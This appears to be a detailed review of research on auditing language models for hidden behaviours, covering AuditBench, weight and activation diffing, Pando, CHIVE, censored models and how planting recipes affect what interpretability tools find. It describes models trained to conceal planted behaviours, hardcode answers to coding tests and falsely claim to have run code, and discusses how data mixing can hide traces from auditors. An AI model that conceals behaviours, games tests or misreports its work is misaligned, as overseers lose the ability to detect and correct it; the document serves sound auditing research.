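Each rate averages 896 runs, so its standard error on these particular models is at most about 1.7 percentage points. Chance could easily explain the small gap between chat alone and the three unscaffolded tools, but not the gains from scaffolding. Having only 14 behaviours adds uncertainty that more runs would not reduce.

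Text completion gives the model raw text, such as the beginning of a letter, and lets it continue without chat formatting. The scaffolded version succeeded on 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with SFT concealment and 82.6% with KTO. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so its average on the transcript-distilled models must be only about 31%. Most of its advantage therefore comes from models trained on documents describing their own behaviour, and continuing a document is a natural way to recover that text.

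Petri, the automated agent from Anthropic's sabotage audits, ran separately on each model, and the investigator could read summaries of the 50 highest-scoring transcripts. The summaries helped with some behaviours and hurt with others. The investigator identified the model that defers to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone, but identified the model that cares about animal welfare in 37, down from 60. Petri's standard scenarios mostly offer opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, which few of the 14 behaviours involve.

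The results for the five white-box tools depend on how the researchers trained the model. On document-trained models with SFT concealment, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. On transcript-distilled models with SFT concealment, they made almost no difference. On KTO models, they averaged 3.5 points below chat for document-trained models and 3.8 points below for transcript-distilled ones. Over all four groups, the five tools averaged about the same as chat. Honesty steering was 13 points below chat, so the other four must average about 3 points above chat. The best were activation oracles and a steering vector that pushes the model towards the kind of answer it gives when an auditor writes a confessional opening for it.

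The researchers chose tool settings, such as steering strength, by testing them on 12 of the 56 models, all with SFT concealment, which may explain some of the white-box tools' advantage on SFT models. The paper's strongest example in favour of sparse autoencoders is also one of these 12, a document-trained model that is sceptical of AI regulation when specific laws come up. The autoencoder's features pointed to AI governance, and the agent identified the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs with it, compared with 1 with chat alone, 14 with activation oracles and 15 with scaffolded text completion.

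### The tool-to-agent gap

Running thousands of audits is expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without an investigator agent. In one test, they gave a tool's outputs to Haiku 4.5 in a single prompt and asked for ten guesses. In another, a classifier that was given the planted behaviour judged whether each output would point a blind auditor towards it. Some tools did well on these tests but didn't improve the agent's success rate, which the researchers call the *tool-to-agent gap*. They give three reasons for this gap.

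In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. As a result, agents found only about 15% of the document-trained behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably brings out. Agents also used prefilling badly, often starting the model's answer with words it would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding helps because a second model writes a large and varied set of inputs, including ones the agent might not have thought of.

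Noisy tools can also distract an agent from a search that was going well. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of these agents spent their questions on ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that agents with chat alone almost never raised. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agents investigated those instead.

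Finally, an agent may have good evidence but fail to work out what it means. On a model that hardcodes answers to coding tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code. Another model's planted behaviour was to grow more enthusiastic over a conversation. Petri's summaries described this, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy. The classifier in the static test had an easier task because it was given the answer and only had to recognise evidence for it.

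A ranking of tools on AuditBench therefore partly measures how well Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, uses them. Sheshadri and colleagues think scaffolding may matter less as agents improve. Because of the gap, Wang and colleagues scored tool outputs and agent success separately when they audited their own models with planted clinical biases.

### Later methods tested on AuditBench

Several later methods compare the finetuned model with the model it came from. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* describes one that works on the weights. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes the change that finetuning made to a weight matrix as a sum of simple parts, ordered by size:

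ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

In each part, u and v are directions and σ is the strength. The method keeps only the first part of every matrix. The guess is that the strongest part carries the planted behaviour and the weaker ones carry the training against confession. The stable rank, (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)/σ₁², was mostly between 1 and 2 in AuditBench models, so the first part usually makes up at least half of the sum of the squared strengths.

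They then asked each reduced model 15 questions that invite a confession and had GPT-5 make ten guesses from the answers. The success rate was 85–98% on document-trained models and 18–38% on transcript-distilled ones. They suggest that models trained on descriptions of a behaviour are more aware of it, and so can reveal more about it once the concealment is gone. These scores are not directly comparable with those in the table, because GPT-5 replaced AuditBench's own investigator.

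AuditBench may also suit this method unusually well. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the behaviour and the concealment as separate adapters and added them together, which could make them easier to separate than if the model had learned both in one run. When the SVD researchers tried the method on the Llama copy of the reward-model sycophant, keeping one part revealed none of its 52 biases, and keeping two or three parts revealed three.

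*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (ICML 2026) pairs this method with adversarial decoding, which compares the finetuned model's next-token scores with a reference model's at each step and exaggerates the differences. This can bring out words that finetuning has made more likely but that the model would still rarely produce. Adversarial decoding matched the SVD method's performance and also worked without the original model, using a reference model with a safety prompt instead.

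In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to report their own behaviour. They planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of Llama, then trained a single LoRA adapter that makes any of these copies describe its behaviour when added to it. They then used DPO to favour accurate descriptions over invented ones. On AuditBench models, which the adapter had not seen in training, agents with this tool succeeded 59% of the time. In the same comparison, the next-best tool scored 53% and the best white-box tool 44%. Sheshadri and colleagues have since reported 58.0% for scaffolded text completion, so the adapter's lead may have almost disappeared.

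With the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 models described their planted behaviour correctly at least once. But Shenoy and colleagues report a high false-positive rate, because models often claimed behaviours from the adapter's training set that they did not have. AuditBench's scoring hardly penalises this, since an agent can make nine false guesses out of ten and still pass. The adapter was also less effective on behaviours that were already in the model it was trained on. When the behaviour was already present, the share of correct reports fell from 22% to 8% for one AuditBench behaviour and from 26% to 10% for another. Auditors should therefore expect weaker results when they suspect a behaviour in the original model rather than in a later finetune.

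The most recent method starts from a suspicion and tests it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour while letting only a small, random fraction p of the adapter's numbers change. They then compute

R = (behaviour score after training the fraction p) / (behaviour score after training everything)

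A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up more easily and so have a higher R than a model without it. From the smaller Qwen set, Kane and colleagues kept seven models that clearly showed their planted behaviour, using criteria registered in advance. The method separated all seven from ordinary Qwen, most clearly when 10–20% of the adapter could change. The training examples only had to be on a related topic. For instance, the researchers used answers in favour of deploying powerful AI quickly for the model sceptical of AI regulation.

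The method also detected behaviours that nobody had planted, including a tendency in one Qwen model to claim it had run code when it had not. At p = 5%, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for two others that an earlier search had failed to find in the model. An auditor still has to think of the behaviour first, and many of the AuditBench agents failed at this step. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with other tools in a realistic audit.

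A planted behaviour may be weak, which is why they had to select models. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes agents that compare two models and do better than single-model auditors when the change is subtle. On a model trained to have a secret behaviour, the agents found differences from the base model but not the intended one. The researchers attribute this to the model organism rather than the agents. If they are right, grading the agents against the training goal would have counted a correct audit as a failure.

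### Whether the results count against white-box research

The weak scores of white-box tools started an argument in the comments on the post by Sheshadri and colleagues on LessWrong, a forum used by many alignment researchers. One commenter had expected white-box tools to hold up better because the concealment training had targeted black-box questioning. The commenter saw their failure to do so as a meaningful reason to doubt "top-down" interpretability as an auditing method. This approach searches for high-level concepts in a model's activations without working out the model's detailed mechanisms. The commenter still thought such tools were fairly likely to help detect a model with coherent bad goals, but knew of no strong evidence for it.

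Another commenter partly agreed but distinguished today's white-box methods from those researchers might still invent. The commenter thought the results count mainly against the particular tools and the progress so far, and somewhat against looking for more methods, given how much effort has already gone into the search.

The design of the tools supports the narrower reading. The three best black-box tools let the agent ask a second model to write up to 100 new prompts. The sparse autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle tools always returned the same analysis of 50 generic prompts, and the agent could not use them on a conversation that had made it suspicious. A behaviour that needs a particular trigger may leave little trace on generic prompts. Without scaffolding, the black-box tools did no better than chat, and the white-box tools, except honesty steering, did slightly better than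 chat. The SVD results showed that a white-box method could do very well on document-trained models if the auditor has the original weights.

Results on the models that were hardest to audit give little support to either side. These models had behaviours planted by transcript distillation and were trained against confession with KTO. On them, 9 of the 12 added tools scored below chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones. This uncertainty applies equally to black-box and white-box tools.

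## Measuring what a tool adds beyond questioning the model

An auditor who finds a hidden behaviour with a white-box tool might have found it just as easily by asking the model. Team 3 in the first auditing game, for example, won without interpretability tools. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the *elicitation confounder*. A chat-only control, like the one in AuditBench, solves it only if auditors with and without the tool get comparable access to the model. In a LessWrong recap, one of the *Pando* authors objects that AuditBench gave Petri a much larger budget than the sparse autoencoder.

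### An upper limit on the gain

Let D be the questions and answers an auditor has seen, V any explanation the model has given, W the output of a white-box tool, X a new input and Y the model's yes-or-no answer to it. Write Acc* for the accuracy of the best possible predictor of Y from the information in brackets and X. Zhong and colleagues prove that

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √( I(Y; W | D, V, X) / 2 )

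I is the conditional mutual information, which is how much W reduces the uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows D, V and X. It is measured here in nats, and the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question contains ln 2, or about 0.693 nats. A tool that adds 0.01 nats can raise accuracy by at most √(0.01/2) ≈ 0.071, or about 7 percentage points. If the answers and the explanation already contain everything useful in W, both I and the accuracy gain are zero.

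To prove the bound, let p be the probability of "yes" given D, V and X. The best predictor picks the more likely answer and is right with probability ½ + |p − ½|. Seeing W changes p to p′, so the average gain in accuracy can't exceed the average of |p′ − p|. Pinsker's inequality limits each |p′ − p| to √(KL/2), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart the two probability distributions are. The average of KL is I, and the average of a square root is never more than the square root of the average, so the average gain is at most √(I/2).

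The real gain can be much smaller than this bound. If an auditor is 75% sure of "yes" and the tool moves that to 70% or 80%, the prediction is still "yes", so accuracy stays the same. The bound applies only to ideal predictors. An agent that reasons poorly about the answers it has seen might do better with a tool that adds no information but makes the pattern in them easier to spot.

### How Pando controls what the model explains

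Pando consists of 720 small models, each finetuned to follow a secret decision rule. In one of its three scenarios, the model reads a description of a car and decides whether to buy it. The description has ten fields, five with two possible values (such as new or used) and five numeric (such as price). The rule is a decision tree of depth 1 to 4. A tree of depth 3 always checks the same three of the ten fields, in some order, before reaching a decision. In the other two scenarios, the model chooses a film or judges whether a request violates a policy.

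Zhong and colleagues trained the models in three ways. Some learned to give a faithful explanation after each decision, naming the right fields. Others learned to answer only yes or no. The rest learned to give a confident explanation based on a different tree, which shares no fields with the real one. There are 20 models for each combination of scenario, depth and type of explanation, all LoRA finetunes of Gemma 2 2B. Each model had to follow its rule on more than 95% of test cases.

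An audit starts with ten random inputs and the audited model's decisions on them. GPT-5.1 writes a rule based on these, and GPT-4.1 applies it to 90 other inputs. In the control condition, GPT-5.1 gets only the ten labelled inputs. In the other conditions, it also gets one tool's output on the same ten inputs, so no tool benefits from extra queries. The black-box tool prefills the audited model's answer with "yes, because" or "no, because".

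### Which tools beat the control

| Added to the ten labelled inputs | No explanation | Faithful | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP (a gradient method) | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Prefilled explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

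When the models' explanations were faithful, reading them worked best. When explanations were missing or misleading, the two gradient methods beat the control by about 3 to 5 points. The control was never beaten by more than half a point by the logit lens, the sparse autoencoder or circuit tracing, which maps how features inside the model feed into one another and into the answer. Each average has a 90% confidence interval of about two points either way. Part of that uncertainty comes from differences between models, which affect every method alike because all the methods were tested on the same models and inputs.

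Only the prefill agent saw the model's explanation, so the faithful column compares explanations with tools. It can't show whether a tool would help an auditor who had already read a faithful explanation.

Another of Pando's baselines is a program that generates 200,000 candidate trees, discards those that contradict the ten answers and predicts by a vote among the rest. Without access to the model's internals, it scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions, nearly matching RelP when explanations are misleading. The program has the advantage of being told that the rule is a tree. Even so, better reasoning about the same ten answers can account for much of the accuracy that RelP appears to add.

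The evidence for RelP is stronger on whether the auditor named the right fields. Zhong and colleagues score this with F1, which combines the share of named fields that are correct with the share of correct fields that the auditor named. Without explanations, RelP scored 78.4%, the tree program 68.0% and the control 61.6%. RelP's lead over the control was 6 points at depth 1 and about 23 points at depths 3 and 4. Yet at depth 4, its lead in predicting decisions was only 3.6 points. Knowing which four fields matter doesn't reveal the cutoffs at the 15 branching points in a tree of that depth.

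### Why gradients helped and other readouts did not

Plain gradients measure how sensitive the decision is to each input token. Let Δ be the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", and let e be the list of numbers that represents one token. The token's importance is the size of ∂Δ/∂e, which is large if a small change to e would change Δ a lot. A field's importance is the sum of its tokens' importances. RelP calculates importance in the same way, but with modified rules for passing the signal back through the network.

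To see what each tool's scores reflected, Zhong and colleagues took 80 of the car models and measured how much of the variation in the field scores they could explain. They started with which field was being scored, then added the field's value, and then added whether the field was in the planted rule. The last step explained a further 56% of the variation for RelP, 19% for plain gradients and 2% for the logit lens. The identity of the field explained 47% for the logit lens, which gave some fields higher scores than others whatever the rule was. The autoencoder scores in the table above had almost no relation to either the field's identity or whether it was in the rule.

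One model, for example, recommends buying a car if it is used. For a used BMW, RelP ranked the car's condition first, ahead of its price. A version of the autoencoder tool that kept only features relevant to cars returned some about condition, but also strong ones about BMWs, car models and vehicle safety. These other features describe the input accurately, but they would be much the same if the rule depended on the car's colour.

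According to the recap, the negative results deserve more trust than the positive ones. Pando suits gradient methods because every relevant fact is a labelled field with its own words, whereas a motive in a real model may not correspond to any particular words in the prompt. The ten inputs are also random. An auditor free to choose them could change one field at a time and see whether the decision flips, which would give much of the information that gradients provide.

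The negative results also have limits. Zhong and colleagues did not tune the autoencoders, logit lens or circuit tracer to the finetuned models. When Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the models with DPO, the logit lens improved most on those that regained the most general ability. More work on the auditing agent changed the results little. Claude Code spent about 25 hours trying 78 versions of the agent and ended one to two points above RelP, without finding a new source of information.

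### Predicting what a prompt edit will do

*Would this change your answer?*, published in August 2026, tests tools on behaviours that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues built a pipeline called CHIVE that searches a model's ordinary output for odd behaviour, then varies the prompt to find what triggers it. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 explanations of a script. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but the code did not use them as a maximum and a minimum. After the pipeline renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses.

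CHIVE takes most of its prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and samples 30 responses to each. Claude Opus 4.6 picks out unexpected behaviours that occur at least 30% of the time, writes a yes-or-no question that defines each one, and tests 10 to 15 edits to the prompt. A separate model answers the question for every response, which gives the behaviour's rate before and after each edit.

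The ground truth is this measured change, and Opus's explanation is not used in the scoring. Each test item claims that a particular edit would change the rate by at least 30 points. The claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. Karvonen and colleagues left out the cases in between. With 30 responses on each side, the standard error of the difference is at most 13 points, so chance will rarely produce a change of 50. The false claims are plausible because they come from edits that Opus proposed.

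A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, then estimated the probability that each claim was true. It either read only the transcript or could also make up to five calls to one white-box tool. The score is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the predictor scored 0.814 from the transcript alone, 0.812 with a sparse autoencoder, 0.810 with an activation oracle and 0.808 with a natural language autoencoder. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and with GPT-5.5 as the predictor. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictor, the natural language autoencoder lowered the score from 0.793 to 0.654.

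The tools' output usually described both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. Among 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output included the causal link for only three. Its output also made the predictor more likely to answer that an edit would have no effect, which raised accuracy on false claims from 74% to 81% and lowered it on true ones from 73% to 63%.

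In one such mistake, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on Twitch, but the user had not named a channel. Gemma filled in "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of a different tool. The autoencoder's descriptions were about generating examples of famous streamers, and xQc is one. The predictor concluded that changing the default would make no difference, but the change eliminated the behaviour.

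These results seem to contradict the auditing games, where the same kinds of tools helped. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that narrow finetuning leaves a trace that stands out because nothing in the prompt accounts for it. For instance, when researchers have trained a model to keep a word secret, an auditor can often find the word by looking for a concept that is active at the start of the model's turn but absent from the conversation. In CHIVE, the cause is in the prompt, among many other things that are also active.

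But the two kinds of test also measure different things. An auditing game tests whether an investigator can find what is unusual about a model, while CHIVE tests whether a predictor can tell if a particular detail caused one response. A tool could do well on the first and badly on the second even if both behaviours were natural, so CHIVE doesn't show that tools stop working once a behaviour is natural. CHIVE also leaves out gradient-based tools, the family that did best on Pando, since all three of its tools describe activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and other interventions because these would come close to running the experiment that the predictor is supposed to forecast.

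Some researchers argue that such tools are better suited to suggesting explanations than to choosing between them. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used a natural language autoencoder to explain odd behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models, whose training predated the autoencoder paper, and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The autoencoder may have provided evidence for those explanations, but an auditor could have thought of them without it.

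Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether a model has special knowledge of its own behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict the effects of prompt edits, using about 24,000 claims about the model itself and, in a separate run, the same number about the other model. Each model learned to predict the other as well as the other predicted itself, so at least in this experiment, a model trained to report on itself had no advantage over another model trained on the same data.

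### Censored models as a test of hidden knowledge

Earlier tests of whether auditors can extract hidden knowledge used models that researchers had trained to conceal it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), for example, introduced three families of secret-keeping models. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) instead used Chinese models that often refuse to answer or give false answers when asked about topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models sometimes answer correctly, which suggests that they have the information. Their developers deliberately trained them to censor it, but not to test auditing tools.

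Casademunt and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 topics and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They used ten to tune the methods and 90 for the test. To build the answer key, they sampled 20 answers to each question from GPT-4.1-mini, which is not censored on these topics, and split them into individual facts. They kept the facts that appeared in at least three answers and that a second model had verified, which left more than 1,500. They then sampled ten answers per question from each censored model. A fact counted as revealed if the answers stated it more often than they contradicted it.

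| Method | Needs the weights | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | No | 68.8% | 26.5% |
| System prompt asking for honesty or accuracy | No | 76.1% | 26.9% |
| 16 truthful answers placed before the question | No | 85.9% | 49.7% |
| Raw text completion | No | 85.1% | 60.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 84.9% | 39.5% |
| Removing the "refusal" direction | Yes | 85.7% | 42.5% |
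| Finetuning on unrelated honest answers | Yes | 77.3% | 73.2% |

On the larger model, the best methods with access to the weights did about as well as the best without it. On the smaller one, finetuning revealed 12 points more than the best method without access, while steering did much worse than text completion. The text completion prompt is a made-up analysis of a censored "Chinese AI" that stops just before an "Unbiased AI" answers, and the model then writes that answer. Some methods may work by disrupting the censorship rather than by encouraging honesty, since filling the prompt with unrelated chat also made Qwen's answers more truthful.

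The two best black-box methods also worked on much larger models. DeepSeek-R1 revealed 26% of the facts when asked normally, 87% with text completion and 92% with truthful examples.

The facts in the answer key come from GPT-4.1-mini, and Qwen may not have learned all of them. When a method extracts a fact, it must have come from Qwen, because none of the added examples or training data dealt with the censored topics. But the smaller model still left out 27% of the facts after finetuning, and it may have suppressed them or never learned them. The test can therefore rank methods by how much they reveal, but it can't measure how much hidden knowledge they miss.

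Casademunt and colleagues also tested ways to detect false answers, leaving out answers that were hard to classify as true or false. The simplest was to show a model its own answer as if another model had written it and ask whether it was accurate. Averaged over true and false answers, this was right 86.3% of the time for the larger model and 83.2% for the smaller one. A probe on the model's activations was right 71.3% of the time for the larger model and 82.7% for the smaller one, so its main advantage was that it needed less compute. Asking the smaller model directly whether its last answer had been inaccurate was right only 34.4% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

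They also tried sparse autoencoders, hiding any feature descriptions that mentioned Chinese topics so the tool could not simply work as a keyword search. A few features seemed to add information, but most only reflected the words that had activated them.

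## How the way a behaviour is planted changes what tools find

Karvonen and colleagues suspected that white-box tools did better in the auditing games than on CHIVE because narrow finetuning (training on data about a single topic or behaviour) leaves a trace that stands out. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) had already found that narrow finetuning changed a model's activations even on unrelated text, and that the change revealed the topic of the finetuning. Most model organisms come from narrow finetuning, so a tool's score may depend as much on how researchers planted the behaviour as on how good the tool is.

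### The Activation Difference Lens

The method of Minder and colleagues, the *Activation Difference Lens*, needs both the finetuned model and the version from before finetuning. Both models read 10,000 passages of ordinary web text. For each of the first five token positions j, the auditor computes

δ_j = E over x of [ h_ft(x, j) − h_base(x, j) ]

where h(x, j) is the middle layer's activation at position j of passage x, in the finetuned model (ft) or the original (base). Differences that depend on the passage tend to cancel out in the average, which leaves whatever finetuning added to all of them.

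The auditor then turns δ_j into text. One way is to decode it into single tokens with either the logit lens or Patchscope, which inserts the vector into a prompt of repeated words so that the model writes the word the vector most resembles. The other is to steer the finetuned model with δ_j while it answers unrelated requests, at the highest strength that still gives coherent text. Training only on number sequences had given one test model a preference for cats. Decoding produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and steering produced "cozy cat coffee" in response to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

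Minder and colleagues tried this on 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give bad advice, six played a guessing game with a secret word, and one was the cat-loving model. An agent running on GPT-5 had to work out the purpose of the finetuning, and another model graded its answer from 1 to 5.

| What the agent had | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
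|---|---|---|
| Lens output and 5 prompts to both models | 91% | 30% |
| Lens output only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 prompts to both models, no lens | 39% | 1% |

The agent could get a grade of 2 on a model with false beliefs about baking, for example, just by saying that the finetuning was about cakes. So the lens was much better at revealing the topic of the finetuning than what the model had learned about it.

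### Why the trace looks like overfitting

If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions on all of them by making cake words more likely from the first token. Training does not penalise this bias, because the data contain no text about anything else.

To test this explanation, Minder and colleagues removed the trace while the model was running. They replaced the part of each activation that lies along δ with the corresponding part from the original model:

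h′ = P h_base + (I − P) h_ft, with P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

P projects onto the direction of δ, so the rest of the activation stays unchanged. In all three models tested, predictions of the finetuning documents got worse. In the Qwen and Llama models, predictions of ordinary text got better, so the trace had helped on the finetuning data and hurt elsewhere, which is overfitting. The result for Gemma on ordinary text was unclear, because replacing almost any part of its activations did some harm.

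Training a model for general chat left little or no trace, and adapting one to a specialist field left a weaker trace than narrow finetuning did. The narrow finetuning trace was still detectable when the model was compared with the original pretrained model, even though that difference also included all of the chat training. So the organisms carried a signal that ordinary post-training doesn't seem to produce, and a tool that depends on this signal might do much worse on a naturally acquired behaviour. Auditors can't test this directly on the chat models, because those models had no known hidden behaviour to find.

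### Seven recipes for the same behaviour

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the planting method matters by planting the same three harmless quirks in different ways. One set of models treats eight false facts about baking cakes as true (such as that butter should be used straight from the freezer), another favours Italian food, and the third brings up submarines when the subject is military.

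The researchers planted each quirk with seven recipes. Six are post-hoc, meaning they finetune a finished model, using transcripts, synthetic documents or DPO, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data.

The seventh recipe, *integrated DPO*, puts the quirk into the model's original post-training. This was possible because Ai2 has published the whole training pipeline of OLMo 2 1B, a small predecessor of Olmo 3. The pipeline's DPO stage used 378,301 pairs of responses. Szablewski and colleagues changed or added less than 2.5% of the pairs and reran the stage from the checkpoint before it. For the Italian quirk, they rewrote the chosen response in about 1.2% of the pairs to feature Italian food. For the cake quirk, they added synthetic pairs whose two responses differ in a single false fact. They wanted to approximate a dataset that had happened to favour the quirk all along.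 A run took about four hours on four H100 GPUs, compared with half an hour on one A100 for a post-hoc recipe.

They repeated all of this on Gemma 3 1B. Its original post-training data are not public, so they added OLMo's DPO stage to the finished model and integrated the quirk into that stage. The Gemma version is therefore a weaker imitation of ordinary training.

### Matching how often the models show the quirk

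A model that mentions submarines constantly is easier to detect than one that rarely does. A fair comparison of recipes therefore requires *expression-rate matching*, which means adjusting the training until every version shows the behaviour about equally often. Szablewski and colleagues did this by varying the learning rate and the amount of data, then measured how often each version showed the behaviour on 435 new prompts. All versions came within 6 percentage points of the integrated one, except the OLMo cake models trained on documents, which showed the behaviour about 24% of the time instead of 31%. AuditBench did not match expression rates, so the differences it found between planting methods may partly reflect how strongly each model shows its behaviour.

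The rates differ a lot between quirks. In the OLMo models they are roughly 23–31% for cakes, 9–15% for Italian food and 75–81% for submarines. Ordinary OLMo already mentions submarines in 21% of its answers to the military prompts. It favours Italian food in 3% of its answers about food, so the Italian quirk is a fairly small change.

On unrelated prompts, no model in the main analysis showed its quirk more than 1% of the time. Szablewski and colleagues also gave a language model samples of each organism's ordinary answers and asked it to guess the quirk. It did moderately well on the OLMo submarine models trained on documents. Because these models were too easy to recognise without any tool, the researchers left them out of the main results, along with their Gemma counterparts.

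### Integrated and distilled models were harder to read

The researchers tested four white-box tools on the difference between each organism's activations and those of its ancestor, the checkpoint from before the DPO stage. The tools were activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that corrects for how representations change from layer to layer. For the oracle test, the researchers ran each organism and its ancestor on 20 prompts unrelated to the quirk. The oracle described the activation differences, and a language model that had not been given the quirk tried to infer it from the descriptions.

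They also made *distilled* organisms by training a clean student model on a teacher organism's answers until the student showed the quirk about as often as the teacher did. Each student had a different base model from its teacher (Gemma students for OLMo teachers and vice versa), because models with a shared base can pass on traits through text that seems unrelated to those traits.

| Models | Number | Quirk identified with activation oracles |
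|---|---|---|
| All directly trained organisms | 38 | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO organisms only | 6 | 10.8% |
| All students of trained organisms | 75 | 16.3% |
| Students of transcript-trained teachers | 24 | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained teachers | 15 | 21.7% |
| Students of post-hoc DPO teachers | 24 | 6.0% |
| Students of integrated DPO teachers | 12 | 4.8% |

The 41.1% average covers all seven recipes on both base models, so it includes the six integrated organisms. If every model counts equally, the post-hoc organisms alone average about 47%, so the gap between post-hoc and integrated training is wider than the gap between the two published averages. The students' teachers are split among the recipes in nearly the same proportions as the trained organisms, so a different mix of recipes does not explain the fall from 41.1% to the students' 16.3%. But students of DPO teachers were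 much harder to read than the other students, and were the only ones harder to read than the integrated organisms.

Six integrated models are a small sample, but the pattern was consistent. With both oracles and steering, the integrated version had the lowest or second-lowest score, or very close to it, for every quirk on both base models. With the logit lens, the one exception was the Italian quirk in OLMo.

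The training recipe can greatly change what a tool finds, even when models show the planted behaviour at similar rates. Three OLMo submarine models bring up submarines in 75–81% of their answers to military prompts. At the last layer, relevant words received 69% of the logit lens probability after training on unmixed transcripts, 21% after unmixed post-hoc DPO and 3% after integrated DPO.

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that post-hoc organisms may be easy to read partly because their training data have an unnatural style. A student learns the quirk from its teacher's ordinary answers, so it doesn't pick up that style. This doesn't explain why students of transcript-trained teachers were nearly five times as easy to read as students of post-hoc DPO teachers. Training on transcripts may change the teacher's own writing more than DPO does, so that some of the unnatural style carries over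 to the student. Students were also among the easiest to read when their teacher was an ordinary model with the quirk written into its prompt, but these teachers often showed the quirk where it didn't belong, which makes the comparison less clear.

When the researchers generated new training data for the submarine quirk and matched the expression rates again, the logit lens and steering generally found less, and the ranking of the recipes changed. Changing the base model also reordered the recipes for some quirks. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, which suggests that the gaps between recipes are not just noise from training. But the researchers tested this only on the cake quirk in OLMo, which the tools rarely found anyway.

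The researchers also tried activation oracles and the logit lens without a reference model. Both usually did worse than with one, and an auditor of a commercial model may not have a reference. Sparse autoencoders did poorly even with a reference. Of 12 Gemma organisms, only one scored above the noise level on unrelated prompts.

### Whether unrelated data hide a planted behaviour

If the trace comes from overfitting to uniform data, adding varied data should weaken it. Minder and colleagues tested this by training models on 40,000 synthetic documents plus different amounts of web text. Adding as few as 4,000 web texts clearly reduced the trace, and with 40,000 the agents could no longer reach an average grade above 2. Minder and colleagues therefore recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while ensuring the model still learns the behaviour.

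Szablewski and colleagues used the same one-to-one ratio and found no consistent effect. In eight comparisons of OLMo models, mixing clearly lowered the oracle's accuracy in two, raised it in two and left it about the same in four. The logit lens tended to find less in mixed models, but many of its readings were too close to the noise level to compare.

The two experiments held different things constant. Minder and colleagues fixed the number of planted documents and let the strength of the behaviour vary. Their mixed models also believed the false facts less. This drop was largest in the Llama model, whose trace disappeared with the smallest amount of added text. Mixing may therefore appear to help partly because the model learned less. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Qwen and Gemma models kept more of their false beliefs and still lost much of the trace.

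Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength of the behaviour fixed, so the training varied. In the document group, their unmixed Italian model trained on 224 documents. The mixed one trained on 1,152, half of them unrelated, at twice the learning rate. Either the higher learning rate or the planted documents, which were more than twice as many, could have offset the effect of mixing. The scale was also different, since all of their document-trained OLMo models trained on fewer than 1,500 documents.

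The studies also used different tools, but that is probably not the main reason they disagree. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang and colleagues applied the Activation Difference Lens to the OLMo organisms and measured the share of decoded tokens that related to the quirk. For the Italian models trained on documents, mixing in other data at a one-to-one ratio reduced the share from 4.6% to 0.3%. For the cake models, the share was 22.5% without mixing and 25.2% with it. The same tool and ratio produced opposite results for the two quirks, so researchers who mix in other data still have to check whether it removed the trace.

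### Checking organisms for damage

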